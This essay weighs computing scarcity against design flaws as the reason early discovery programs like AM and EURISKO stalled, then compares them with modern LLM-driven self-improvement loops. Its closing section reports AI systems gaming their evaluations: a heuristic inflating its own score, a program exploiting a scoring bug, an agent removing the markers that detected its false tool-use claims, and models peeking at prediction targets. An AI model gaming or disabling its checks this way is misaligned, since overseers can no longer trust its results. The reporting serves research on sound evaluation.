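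Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, an early twentieth-century treatise on logic. It is often called the first AI program. It worked backwards and forwards from axioms using a few fixed methods, such as substituting an expression for a variable, and it could reuse any theorem it had proved. In 1957 it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2.

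Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, ran a 1963 version of the Logic Theorist's original code by writing a new interpreter for its obsolete programming language. The program attempted 23 theorems and proved 16, or about 70%. This is close to the 73% success rate of 1957, although the list of theorems was different. The whole run took a few seconds on a laptop and would probably have taken hours on the 1950s machine.

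The seven failures include the law that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Each attempt was limited to 50 subproblems and 50 substitutions, and the program could not start a new subproblem after 20,000 interpreter steps. Shrager considers the results consistent with how the original behaved under its search limits, but he doesn't say which limit ended each failed attempt, or whether the program had run out of things to try.

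The compute-scarcity explanation fits if the Logic Theorist failed because it hit its limits, since its slow machine made limits necessary. But if its methods could not reach the proofs, no machine would have helped. Raising all three limits a thousandfold could show which is true. At the speed of Shrager's run, seven attempts of 20 million steps each would take perhaps twenty minutes.

Shrager's experience also shows that bugs can be hard to recognise when restarting an old discovery program. After he had fixed the crashes, the Logic Theorist still missed easy proofs, looped endlessly, and sometimes failed to register a proof it had found. A program that searches by rules of thumb is expected to try paths that lead nowhere, so he could not easily tell a bug from normal behaviour. The last fault was in a function for copying lists. Because the manual's description was misleading, he traced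 the fault by comparing his version with punched cards from 1962, with help from language models, and fixed it by changing one line.

### What survives of AM and EURISKO

For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check his results, and he told people who asked that he had kept no copies of the programs. In November 2023, a few months after his death, White_Flame described finding them in an online archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Lenat's 1976 thesis had named the files that made up AM and jokingly invited readers to steal them. White_Flame searched for those names and found Lenat's whole directory, which had been password-protected while he was alive.

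Programmers have been able to run EURISKO since 2024 under Medley, a modern revival of the Interlisp system for which Lenat wrote it. A programmer called seveno4 got it working "with almost no changes" and posted instructions with Lenat's code. Neither those instructions nor White_Flame's account reports a long run or any discovery from one.

The recovered programs may also be incomplete. White_Flame thought that EURISKO "might be complete", but its files and those for the fleet game were mixed in with Lenat's other work. AM's files are easier to identify, but they come from different dates. According to white-flame's notes, the file CON6 is much newer than the rest, so an older copy may be the right one. White-flame also notes that someone split another file in two after the thesis.

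EURISKO's long runs took place on the Xerox 1100, not on the laboratory's main computer, so the archive may not contain the heuristics and slots it built up. In that case, a new run would begin from Lenat's starting rules. It could still test whether the program can improve itself, but it would not continue from where EURISKO stalled.

### A run that could settle the simplest compute claim

Researchers could now test whether EURISKO, exactly as Lenat wrote it, only needed a more powerful computer. Mathematics is the best subject for this test because EURISKO's record was weakest there.

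The experimenters should first reproduce the original result. If a person inspected the heuristics as often as Lenat did, they would have to remove bad ones only about 40 times in the first 1,000 concepts, which would take a few days. If the program produced far fewer interesting concepts than Lenat's 200, the experimenters should look for a fault in the port before blaming the design.

EURISKO would then run without human help until it had considered 10 million concepts. If Medley on a modern computer runs 10,000 times faster than the Xerox 1100, the run would take 500 hours, or about three weeks. That speed is a guess, but Karpathy's laptop was 3,000 times faster than a 1989 workstation, which was itself several years newer than the Xerox. The experimenters would have to remove memory limits and set the program to restart from its last saved state after a crash.

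Because nobody can read 10 million concepts, mathematicians could rate a random sample of 100 from each stage of the run, without knowing which stage a concept came from. If a fifth of the concepts at a stage were interesting, the share in the sample would usually be within about 8 percentage points of that. The mathematicians would also rate some of the first 1,000 concepts, because their standards may differ from Lenat's.

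A second copy of EURISKO should run with its heuristics frozen. If it did just as well, editing them would have contributed nothing, and EURISKO would be only a search program with good starting heuristics, much as Dietterich suspected of AM. A third copy should work on the fleet game, where it can test its ideas in simulated battles and reject bad ones. If that copy kept improving while the mathematics copy stalled, the lack of a test would be a better explanation for the stall than too little computation.

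| Measure | If scarce computation caused the stall | If the design caused the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Share of interesting concepts | Stays near a fifth, or falls slowly | Falls towards zero early in the run |
| Interesting concepts after 10 million | Up to 2 million | Not many more than the first 200 |
| Copy that edits its rules, against the frozen copy | Pulls further ahead | Does no better, or does worse as bad rules reward themselves |
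| Definitions | Stay usable as input to new ones | Grow longer until edits to them fail |

If Lenat is right that missing knowledge was the problem, the mathematics run should also stall, but it could recover after the experimenters added a large body of everyday facts and analogies, perhaps from Cyc. The new facts would make little difference if the problem was the program's design.

A steady hit rate would be strong evidence against the design-error explanation. A stall would refute only the claim about this one program, not Moravec's and Sutton's broader claims. Researchers could also replace Lenat's inspections with a language model and continue the run, but they would then be testing a different program.

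The result might well fall in between. EURISKO's first 1,000 concepts included 200 interesting ones. Suppose each tenfold increase in concepts considered yielded another 200. After 10 million concepts, it would have found 1,000 interesting ones. It would seem to have almost stopped, because the last 200 would have taken 90% of the run. Yet on computers that kept getting exponentially faster, it would make discoveries at a steady rate, the pattern *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* found in chess and Go.

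## Whether scarcity and design can be separated as causes

Even a perfect rerun of EURISKO might not settle which cause of the stall mattered more. A faster machine and a better design might each help a little alone but enormously together, and the credit each gets would then depend on how people choose to divide it.

### Dividing a gain of nine

Suppose a discovery program scores 1 for its results on the computer of its day. A new computer alone would raise the score to 2, and so would a new design alone. Both together would raise it to 10.

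| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 1 | 2 |
| New design | 2 | 10 |

The total gain is 9 points. If you count the machine first, it raises the score from 1 to 2, so it gets credit for 1 point and the design gets credit for the other 8. If you count the design first, these credits are reversed. The table gives no reason to prefer either order.

The two changes add only 2 points separately. The other 7 are the interaction:

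$$10 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 7$$

Whichever change you count second gets credit for all of the interaction between the two. In the swap experiment on SAT solvers, for example, new hardware accounts for 20 of the 122 extra formulas solved if you count it first and 89 if you count it second.

One solution is to average each change's contribution over the possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this method in the 1950s for dividing what a group earns together. Here it credits each change with 4.5 points, the same as splitting the interaction equally.

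Shapley's method is a reasonable way to divide money, but it doesn't show whether a faster computer would help without a change in design. Suppose each change alone had raised the score to 5.5, and both together to 10. The averages would again be 4.5 each, but a faster computer alone would be well worth buying, whereas in the original example it would be nearly useless.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or as ratios. If both changes together had raised the score only to 4, the calculation above would give an interaction of 1. But each change would have doubled the score, so there would be no interaction when measured in ratios.

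### When either obstacle is enough

A stall is even harder to attribute partly to scarcity and partly to design. Suppose the program needs a score of at least 5 to keep making discoveries. It then succeeds only with both the new machine and the new design, and stalls in the other three cases.

A common test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. In this example, neither the old machine nor the old design passes the test, because the program would still have stalled if only one of them had been replaced. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their stock example is a victim whom two people shoot at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. The victim would have died without either one of the shots, but the shots clearly caused the death. So the test has to cover both causes together, which leaves no sensible way to attribute, say, 60% of the outcome to one of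 them.

Scarcity and design both seem to have limited AM's runs. According to Lenat's 1976 thesis, a typical run executed about 200 tasks in an hour of processor time and took AM from 115 concepts to about 300. It ended because AM ran out of space, but Lenat adds that its performance was already getting worse. More memory would have prolonged a run that was in decline, and a program with better heuristics would still have hit the same memory limit.

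Lenat blamed AM's design more than a shortage of computation. He wrote that its progress was halted "not so much by cpu time" as by a lack of rules for making new rules. His judgment deserves some weight because he watched the runs, but he had never seen AM run with a hundred times the memory.

### How scarcity shaped AM

The two-by-two table treats the machine and the design as separate choices, which they were not for AM. Lenat and Brown recalled that they had to change its representations "time and time again just to gain a few hundred precious list cells". (A list cell is the small unit of memory from which Lisp builds its data.)

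Some of these savings limited what AM could do. Every task on its agenda came with reasons, and a small formula gave each reason a number. AM kept only the number, and Lenat says he discarded the formula merely to save space and time. The reasons were English sentences that AM could compare but not analyse. So it could not later work out why it had rated a task highly, which a program meant to improve its own judgment would need to do.

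AM also limited the processor time and memory each task could use. In one of Lenat's examples, a task to find examples of sets gets 20 seconds and 200 list cells, and it runs out of cells long before it runs out of time. On a faster processor, the task would still stop after finding the same examples. Lenat had written the memory limit into the program, so it would have constrained AM even on a machine with plenty of memory.

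Scarcity also made heuristics look essential. AM usually had about 4,000 blank slots to fill, and a task took about 18 seconds. Trying them all would have taken 20 hours of processor time, but a typical run lasted one hour. AM therefore had to choose well, and Lenat put most of his effort into the rules for choosing. On a machine 10,000 times faster, the whole list would have taken about seven seconds.

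Lenat didn't think that speed would have changed this for long, because each new concept brings dozens of new blank slots. He argued that a faster machine gives only a constant speed-up, while the search grows exponentially. In a footnote he mentions that Paul Cohen disagreed and thought that machine speed should be the key to an automated mathematician. (Cohen had won the Fields Medal for proving that the standard axioms of set theory do not settle the continuum hypothesis.)

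At least one flaw in AM came from its design rather than from a shortage of computation. Lenat let the condition of a heuristic be almost any piece of Lisp code, as long as it ran quickly and changed nothing. He wrote that this "excessive freedom" later made it hard for AM to inspect its heuristics or make new ones, and that he had not foreseen that it would need to. A bigger computer would not have helped him foresee this, but he might have noticed the problem sooner if each experiment had taken seconds instead of hours.

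Lenat's advice changed as the shortages changed. In a draft on efficiency in AI programs, Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr (1979) assumed that storage was plentiful, processing time was limited and knowledge was hard to acquire. They recommended storing the same information several times over. A program that knows that dogs are mammals and mammals are animals can work out that dogs are animals, but they thought it should also store that fact if it needs it often. Three years earlier, AM had no room for such duplication because it was short of space for far more important things.

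Lenat and colleagues also recommended that programs monitor and rewrite themselves, partly because this would save processing time. They hoped that self-extending programs could grow larger than people could write by hand. So the reflective architecture, the supposed design error, was partly a response to scarcity.

### How far back to go

Whether scarcity caused the stall depends on when we imagine a faster machine arriving. If it had arrived just before one of AM's runs in 1976, Lenat's program would have been the same, including its limit of 200 cells. Statisticians call the machine's effect in this case the direct effect, because the design stays fixed. If it had arrived in 1970, Lenat would have designed a different program, and the total effect would include the effect of that change. If it had arrived in 1955, his teachers might have taught him a different kind of AI.

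The earlier we imagine computation becoming plentiful, the stronger the compute-scarcity explanation gets, because scarcity then accounts for more of the design. This is why the same-program claim and Sutton's claim about methods that absorb computation can imply opposite answers about AM without contradicting each other. But the evidence also gets weaker. AM's code still exists and someone could run it, but we can't test what a generation of researchers would have designed if they had been trained with more computation.

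People also tend to look for causes among the things they can change. When a match starts a fire, they blame the match rather than the oxygen, because oxygen is nearly always there. Lenat couldn't buy a machine 10,000 times faster, so he looked for faults in his heuristics and representations. Moravec compared computers with brains and saw the computers as the part that had to change. Some of their disagreement may come from what each took for granted.

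### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that available hardware and software have often decided which research ideas succeed. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits existing tools rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Her main example of a loser is the neural network. By her account, researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, by 1963, and by 1989 they had combined it with the convolutional design that later transformed computer vision. Yet deep networks took about three more decades to win wide acceptance. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors did this slowly because data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, could do many of the multiplications at once. In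 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The available languages and hardware favoured symbolic AI for much of that time. Lisp and Prolog, the main AI languages until the mid-1990s, handled logical expressions well but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Hooker adds that most of the special AI computers built in the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine, also favoured logic programming. This complicates the compute-scarcity explanation, because EURISKO stalled even on a machine designed for Lisp, although Lenat still had far too little computing power.

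Program design also affected which hardware was built. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million over two to three years, so a manufacturer needs lasting demand. AM was in decline after an hour, so Lenat had little reason to ask for a week of processor time. Cyc mostly needed more people to enter knowledge. Neural networks kept improving as people gave them more chips, so companies bought more chips and eventually designed their own. A program that can't use extra computation creates no demand for it, and its successors then have less to work with. Because scarcity and design reinforced each other, it is largely arbitrary which one to put first.

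The later machines may also have been the wrong kind for programs like AM. Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, a computer vision design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. If so, symbolic programs could have used only part of the huge growth in computing power since the 1980s.

A weakness of Hooker's definition is that showing an idea won because of its tools requires knowing how it would have done with different tools, which she admits is hard to model. It's also unclear what makes an idea "superior" independently of the machine it runs on. The three modern SAT solvers in the swap experiment ranked in opposite orders on the old and new computers, so which one was best depends on the computer.

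Later writers have mostly accepted her idea and qualified it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available, which helps create a market for those machines. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says the lottery speeds up progress by concentrating effort on whatever works now, but can hold back ideas that don't fit. Its example is text diffusion, a way of generating text that might turn out better than today's transformers but lacks efficient hardware.

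### Improvements that need a large machine

The best measurements of how computation and design interact in current AI come from research on how training language models became more efficient. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

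They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs only a tenth of the computation to do as well as the old one, the gain is 10. They changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as the training rule or the way the network represents the order of words. Most of the changes gave gains of less than 2. The separate gains multiplied to a predicted total of 21.7 over an older kind of network, but the measured total was 7.9. So these improvements partly overlapped, unlike the changes in the two-by-two example.

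Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain on small models, even with generous estimates for improvements they had not tested. To look for the rest, they trained transformers and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared them. LSTMs are older networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation.

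| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| An easy target for prediction error | 7.9 |
| A harder target | 29 |
| Computation typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | about 77 |
| Computation typical of 2023, early recipe for size and data (extrapolated) | 352 |
| The same, with a better recipe (extrapolated) | about 1,300 |

The growth follows from the way error falls with computation. Suppose that the avoidable part of the error is $a_1 C^{-\alpha_1}$ for the LSTM and $a_2 C^{-\alpha_2}$ for the transformer, where $C$ is the computation used in training. If the transformer matches the LSTM with $C/f$ instead of $C$, then

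$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a_1}{a_2}\right)^{1/\alpha_2} C^{\,1-\alpha_1/\alpha_2}$$

The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's, so its gain keeps rising with computation. If both errors fell at the same rate, the exponent on $C$ would be zero and the gain would be the same at every size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over LSTMs grew by about 63% a year while the computation used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At those rates, the gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation.

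The last row of the table depends on how developers divide computation between a bigger network and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues published an influential recipe for this split in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it in 2022 with one known as Chinchilla. The two recipes give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge on larger models. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the experiments, so a shortage of computation helped cause a design mistake.

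Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes whose value depends on size, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla recipe. For very small training runs, they estimate that better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give. Whether algorithms or hardware improved faster therefore depends on the size of the model.

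Measured progress in design also depends on the starting point. If developers train ever larger transformers with one further improvement, mixture of experts, their advantage over LSTMs keeps growing exponentially while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of about 2, so the same series of models shows either rapid progress in design or none.

The extrapolated figures are uncertain. The largest networks in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than leading models, so a small error in the exponent would change the figures a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings may exist for LSTMs, which researchers have studied much less at scale. The measured rise from 7.9 to 29 doesn't depend on the extrapolation, though better settings could change it too.

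Some algorithms might do worse than existing ones on small machines and better on large ones. This possibility matters for the old symbolic programs because a researcher in 1976 who tried such a design would have had good reason to drop it. Scarce computation can therefore make a better design look bad, as well as make it impractical to run, and the researcher would have recorded only that the design was bad.

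*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with an extreme formula. If $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computation used in training, then capability is

$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

When $A$ and $T$ are both 1, capability is 1. Raising only $A$ to 10 leaves capability at 1, raising only $T$ to 10 gives 10, and raising both to 10 gives 100. Better algorithms would therefore not help until there were machines that could use them.

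Another explanation the same paper offers for the pattern is that researchers developed algorithms suited to large machines because their machines were growing. If computers had stopped improving in 2012, the same people might have found many more ways to get good results from small ones. The modest gains on small models would then partly reflect where researchers had looked. This would count against the compute-scarcity explanation, because a shortage of computation would redirect invention instead of stopping it.

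At least one forecast does not depend on this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines whether cheaply trained models will catch up with the leading ones, and finds that its model's results would be the same even if gains increased with computation.

### A narrower question

Although the shares of credit in the two-by-two table are arbitrary, researchers can still use its four scores to answer precise questions, such as whether the old program would have done better on the new machine. It would have scored 2 instead of 1. The interaction doesn't affect that comparison, because the design stays the same.

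Lenat ran some experiments of this kind on AM. He had given each starting concept a worth, a number for how promising it was, mostly between 100 and 600. When he reset them all to 200, AM made the same major discoveries in the same order, but at first each took about three times as long. The delay shrank later because AM corrected the numbers as it ran. Lenat concluded that good starting values were "merely a time-saving device", and a machine three times faster would have saved the same time.

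He then held the worth of every concept, including new ones, permanently at 200. This time the delay grew as AM ran, so no fixed increase in speed could have made up for it. The two trials distinguish a part of the design that computation can replace from a part that it can't, without having to settle whether computation or design matters more in general.

AM also did much worse when Lenat removed certain key concepts. He suspected that an hour of processor time was too short for it to recover and that it would have done so in a longer run, which somebody could now try.

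Separating scarcity from design would first require deciding whether a limit written into the program counts as part of the machine. AM's limit of 200 list cells per task is a line of code, so it seems to belong to the design, but it was there because memory was short. A sensible test would be to run AM twice on a modern computer, once with Lenat's original limits and once with the limits raised in proportion to the new memory. If only the second copy kept making discoveries, a shortage of memory would have stopped the original AM through the limits Lenat wrote into it.

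## What each explanation predicts about present systems

Since about 2022, researchers have rebuilt EURISKO's cycle of proposing a change, testing it and keeping it if it helps, but with a trained language model proposing the changes. This learned proposer replaces the rules of change that Lenat wrote by hand. The three explanations of the stall predict different things about these systems.

| What researchers can observe | If computation was lacking | If the design was wrong | If knowledge was lacking |
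|---|---|---|---|
| Old loops with hand-written or random edits, on modern machines | Start making discoveries again | Stall again | Stall again |
| A weak model in a loop that works with a strong one | Catches up, given enough attempts | Fails, however many attempts it gets | Fails unless someone supplies the missing facts |
| One loop, left running for longer | Keeps improving | Levels off until someone changes a part | Levels off until it gets new information |
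| Hand-built structure around the model | Loses its value as models grow | Keeps its value if people design it well | Makes little difference |
| Where the largest gains come from | More computation | Replacing hand-written parts with learned ones | Broad training |

The simplest compute claim, that Lenat's own programs needed a faster machine, predicts that old loops will revive. Sutton's version predicts that structure people build around a model will lose its value, and it doesn't require the old loops to revive.

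Many observations fit all three explanations, so they don't help to choose between them. All three predict that a modern system will outdo EURISKO, because it has far more computation, a different design and far more knowledge. They also predict that this year's language model will do better in a loop than last year's, since developers usually improve computation, design and knowledge together. Success on problems with an automatic test doesn't favour any of the explanations either, because all three are compatible with a search needing some way to recognise a good result. Comparisons are more informative when they keep the model fixed and vary the number of attempts, or keep the number of attempts fixed and vary the source of the proposals.

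### Random edits against learned ones

Lehman and colleagues made such a comparison at OpenAI in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They put one to five bugs into a short program that checks whether four binary digits contain an odd number of ones, then measured how often a single edit repaired them all. When the edits were random, as in genetic programming, the success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and no edit repaired all five. When the edits came from a model trained on code changes that programmers had saved on GitHub, the rate fell only linearly.

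A faster machine can do only so much when the hit rate falls steeply, as it did when AM's definitions grew longer. Suppose a random edit repairs any particular bug one time in a thousand. It then repairs five at once about one time in $10^{15}$, and a machine a million times faster can repair only two more bugs at once in the same time. A search that keeps partial repairs, as AutoML-Zero's did, avoids much of this problem, but only if each repair raises the score.

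Lehman and colleagues compared equal numbers of edits, though, and a learned edit takes far more computation than a random one. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 70 trillion arithmetic operations to write an edit of 500 tokens. A processor core running 100 billion operations a second would need nearly 12 minutes for that, enough time to test about 7 million of AutoML-Zero's tiny learning algorithms. So when tests are very fast, random edits may yield more improvement for the same computation. When a test takes half an hour on several graphics chips, the computation needed to write the edit hardly matters, and the method whose edits succeed more often is better.

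Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described by Romera-Paredes and colleagues in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), used a learned proposer on an open problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line. People wrote a program that builds such a set one point at a time, and left blank only the function that ranks the points. FunSearch gave the language model two earlier versions of that function, ordered by score, and the model wrote a new one. A separate program then ran the new function, checked the resulting set and counted its points.

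FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, while the best known before had 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, and each run took on the order of a million samples from the model.

The FunSearch team found that the choice of language model mattered little, provided it had learned from enough code. This supports the missing-knowledge explanation, but the model needed to know what useful programs look like, which it had learned from examples. It had little use for the kind of everyday facts Lenat collected, such as that water flows downhill.

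### When a stronger model pays

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which edits whole files of up to several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a function of 10 or 20 lines. The language model gets earlier solutions, their scores and background on the problem, and proposes changes to the code. Automatic tests score each new version, and an evolutionary procedure chooses which versions to show the model next.

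AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Tested on more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters and beat it in about a fifth.

The researchers then removed parts of the system and ran it again on matrix multiplication and on the problem of how many spheres can touch another of the same size. It did worse without the evolutionary procedure, without the background in the prompt, or with only a small language model. According to the same paper, FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands.

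So the stronger model helped only after people had changed the design to give it longer programs and more context. Model and design interacted, as new solvers and new computers did in the SAT swap experiment. Someone who had tried a larger model in FunSearch could reasonably have concluded that model size didn't matter.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that proposes its edits. It found a faster way to divide up a matrix multiplication, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. If each round found a new improvement of 1%, doubling the speed of training would take 70 rounds.

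### Programs that rewrite their own improver

EURISKO's attempts to change its control code always caused bugs. Zelikman and colleagues tried something similar with a language model in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). They wrote a short program, the improver, that asks the model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the highest-scoring version. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve.

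With GPT-4 as the proposer, later versions of the improver did better, even on tasks that had not been used to improve them. On one kind of satisfiability problem, the score rose from about 21% with the original improver to about 75% with the improved one. GPT-4 also proposed known search methods, such as keeping several promising candidates at once. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improver got worse as it rewrote itself.

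The failure with GPT-3.5 fits the design-error explanation, which predicts that a weak source of ideas will fail. It doesn't refute the other explanations, because GPT-4 was also trained with more computation and probably on more text. A better test would be to give GPT-3.5 a thousand times as many attempts and see whether it catches up with GPT-4.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took self-editing further. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with the tools and instructions it needs to work on software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it edit its own code. It then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works.

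Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that tries several repairs and picks the best.

Two simpler versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements in the agents did not improve the editing. The other kept only the latest agent, so it could not return to an older one after a bad change. Lenat's morning inspections had given EURISKO similar protection against bad changes.

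This reflective architecture worked, at least for 80 rounds. That is evidence against the idea that a program cannot usefully edit its own control code, and it suggests that EURISKO's trouble lay in the rules that proposed edits and the lack of a good test for those edits. However, the researchers did not let the agents change the language model, the benchmark or the procedure for choosing which agent to edit next. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

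The tools that an agent builds for itself may not stay useful. In 2025 the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool is the command line. With a newer language model, it solved about 65% of a vetted version of SWE-bench, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine reached with an older model after rewriting its own tools. The two scores come from different selections of problems, and newer models may have seen some of the answers in training. Still, Sutton would expect this result. Against this, the tools that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved with one model also raised the scores of other models.

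### How far more attempts go

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, a 2026 paper in Nature by a Google team including Michael Brenner, applied the cycle to scientific programs. The system keeps every version of the program in a tree. A language model rewrites one version, the system runs the result and scores it, and the new version becomes a branch. To choose which version to rewrite next, the system uses a rule adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In its usual form, the rule picks the version $u$ with the highest value of

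$$Q(u) + c\,P(u)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(u)}$$

where $Q(u)$ measures how good the version is, $P(u)$ is its starting weight, $n(u)$ is how often the system has already built on it, $N$ is the total number of such attempts, and $c$ sets how adventurous the search is.

Suppose the best version has a quality of 0.9 and the system has built on it 50 times, while another version has a quality of 0.7 and the system has not yet built on it. With 100 attempts in all and $cP = 0.05$, the best version scores about 0.91 and the weaker one scores 1.2, so the system builds on the weaker one. After two attempts that produce no improvement, the weaker version's score drops to about 0.87, and the system returns to the best version.

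The results included 40 methods for combining measurements of single cells from different laboratories, all of which beat every existing method on a public benchmark. Brenner's team told the journal's referees that this search clearly outperformed taking many independent samples and keeping the best, even when both approaches were given ideas from human experts. In internal comparisons it did about as well as AlphaEvolve, so the choice between a tree and an evolving population seems to matter little.

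They also found that the best score on every task levelled off after 300 to 1,000 versions. EURISKO had considered about a thousand mathematical concepts when its record ended. The resemblance is partly accidental, since a score can level off when little room for improvement is left. But the simplest compute claim predicts that a loop will keep improving with more attempts, and these loops did not. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved results somewhat, but not enough to justify its cost, so the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout.

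New information helped more. The team put summaries of research papers into the model's prompt and had it combine methods that had worked separately, a step they called critical to producing so many new methods. One referee complained that the best single-cell program merely joined an existing method to the previous leader, and would have preferred a completely different approach. That complaint about originality is reasonable, but the result favours the missing-knowledge explanation for the stall, since the loop went further when people gave it more information. The system could use the papers as ordinary text, without anyone translating them into logic as Cyc's staff had to do.

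People had also spent about six months adjusting the system on data-science competitions before trying it on scientific problems. They kept the simplest algorithm that got good results, because many of the additions they tried brought no consistent gain. This fits Sutton's prediction about hand-built structure, although the simple loop that remained was also hand-built and clearly useful.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had language models try to improve the training of other language models, a task closer to Lenat's aim. A model proposes a batch of ideas in plain English, writes the code for each, and receives the experimental results. In later rounds it combines ideas that worked and tries to think of new ones. The researchers ran ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas on each of two problems.

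| Task | Original program | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a small model after training on mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train a small language model to a set error | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in the top row is the best entry from students on a Stanford course, who had the same limit on training time. The other human result comes from a public contest, in which people had cut the training time to about a ninth of what the search achieved.

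On the mathematics task, GPT-5's ideas gave an average accuracy of about 44.5%, below the 48% of the program they were supposed to improve, though the best idea reached 60%. A learned proposer therefore still needs a test to reject its bad suggestions, as EURISKO did. GPT-5 also found much better training methods when it was shown the results of earlier experiments than when it made the same number of attempts (240) independently. It had the same knowledge in both cases, so broad training does not explain the difference.

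In the same loop, more rounds of computation kept raising the best result when Claude 4.5 Opus was the proposer, but helped little with Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5, which levelled off early. However, Si and colleagues tested only three models for ten rounds, and Sonnet found the best solution on the mathematics task in its second round, largely by tuning settings. They also point out that an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The opposite can happen too, because the value of some algorithms depends on scale, so a loop that tests on small models would discard ideas that help only large ones.

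### Training the proposer on its own results

In all these systems, the language model stays the same while the programs around it change. Lenat wanted EURISKO to get better at finding heuristics, and the obvious modern equivalent is to train the language model on the results of its own proposals. Si and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, using reinforcement learning. They based the reward on how well each idea performed and gave none if the code failed to run. For the harder task, they ran 128 experiments at once on 1,024 graphics chips.

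The average idea got better, but the best idea in each round did not. On the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds, counting failures as zero. The model had learned to make safe suggestions. On the language-model task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 by the end. The model also wrote less reasoning before each proposal, probably because longer reasoning led to complicated ideas whose code was more likely to fail.

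As a rough calculation, suppose each idea outside those two has a 2% chance of being excellent. With 77 such ideas, the chance of at least one excellent result is $1 - 0.98^{77}$, or about 79%. With 9, it is about 17%. The average can rise even as this chance falls, because safe ideas rarely fail.

More chips would not obviously have fixed this, since the training did what its reward encouraged and the fault was in the reward people had chosen. The researchers tried adding earlier results to the prompt, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the early rounds. Replacing a hand-written part with a learned one, as the design-error explanation recommends, can therefore cause another stall if people choose the wrong reward.

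### What people still write by hand

People still mostly design the test themselves. Brenner's team agreed with a referee that designing a score is the user's job and can take a lot of scientific creativity. When they used their system to look for an exact formula for radiation from cosmic strings (hypothetical thin defects in space), they had to devise a score that compared each proposed formula with precise numerical calculations. They also wrote that a large part of scientific reasoning is "getting to the question", which they did not expect the tool to do alone, although it had been part of what AM was built to do.

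Researchers also have to protect tests from the programs being tested, as Lenat found when one of EURISKO's heuristics inflated its own score. In STOP, a program exploited a scoring mistake to get an apparent accuracy of over 1,000%. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, given the task of reducing its false claims to have run tools, removed the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims. In experiments by Si and colleagues, models several times changed a network so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers responded as Lenat had, by putting some of the code out of reach, in their case the evaluation code.

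Bigger models and broader training have not removed this problem. A stronger proposer is better at finding flaws in the score as well as real improvements, so a sound test may become more valuable as the model gets stronger. Such tests are an exception to the prediction that hand-built structure becomes worthless.

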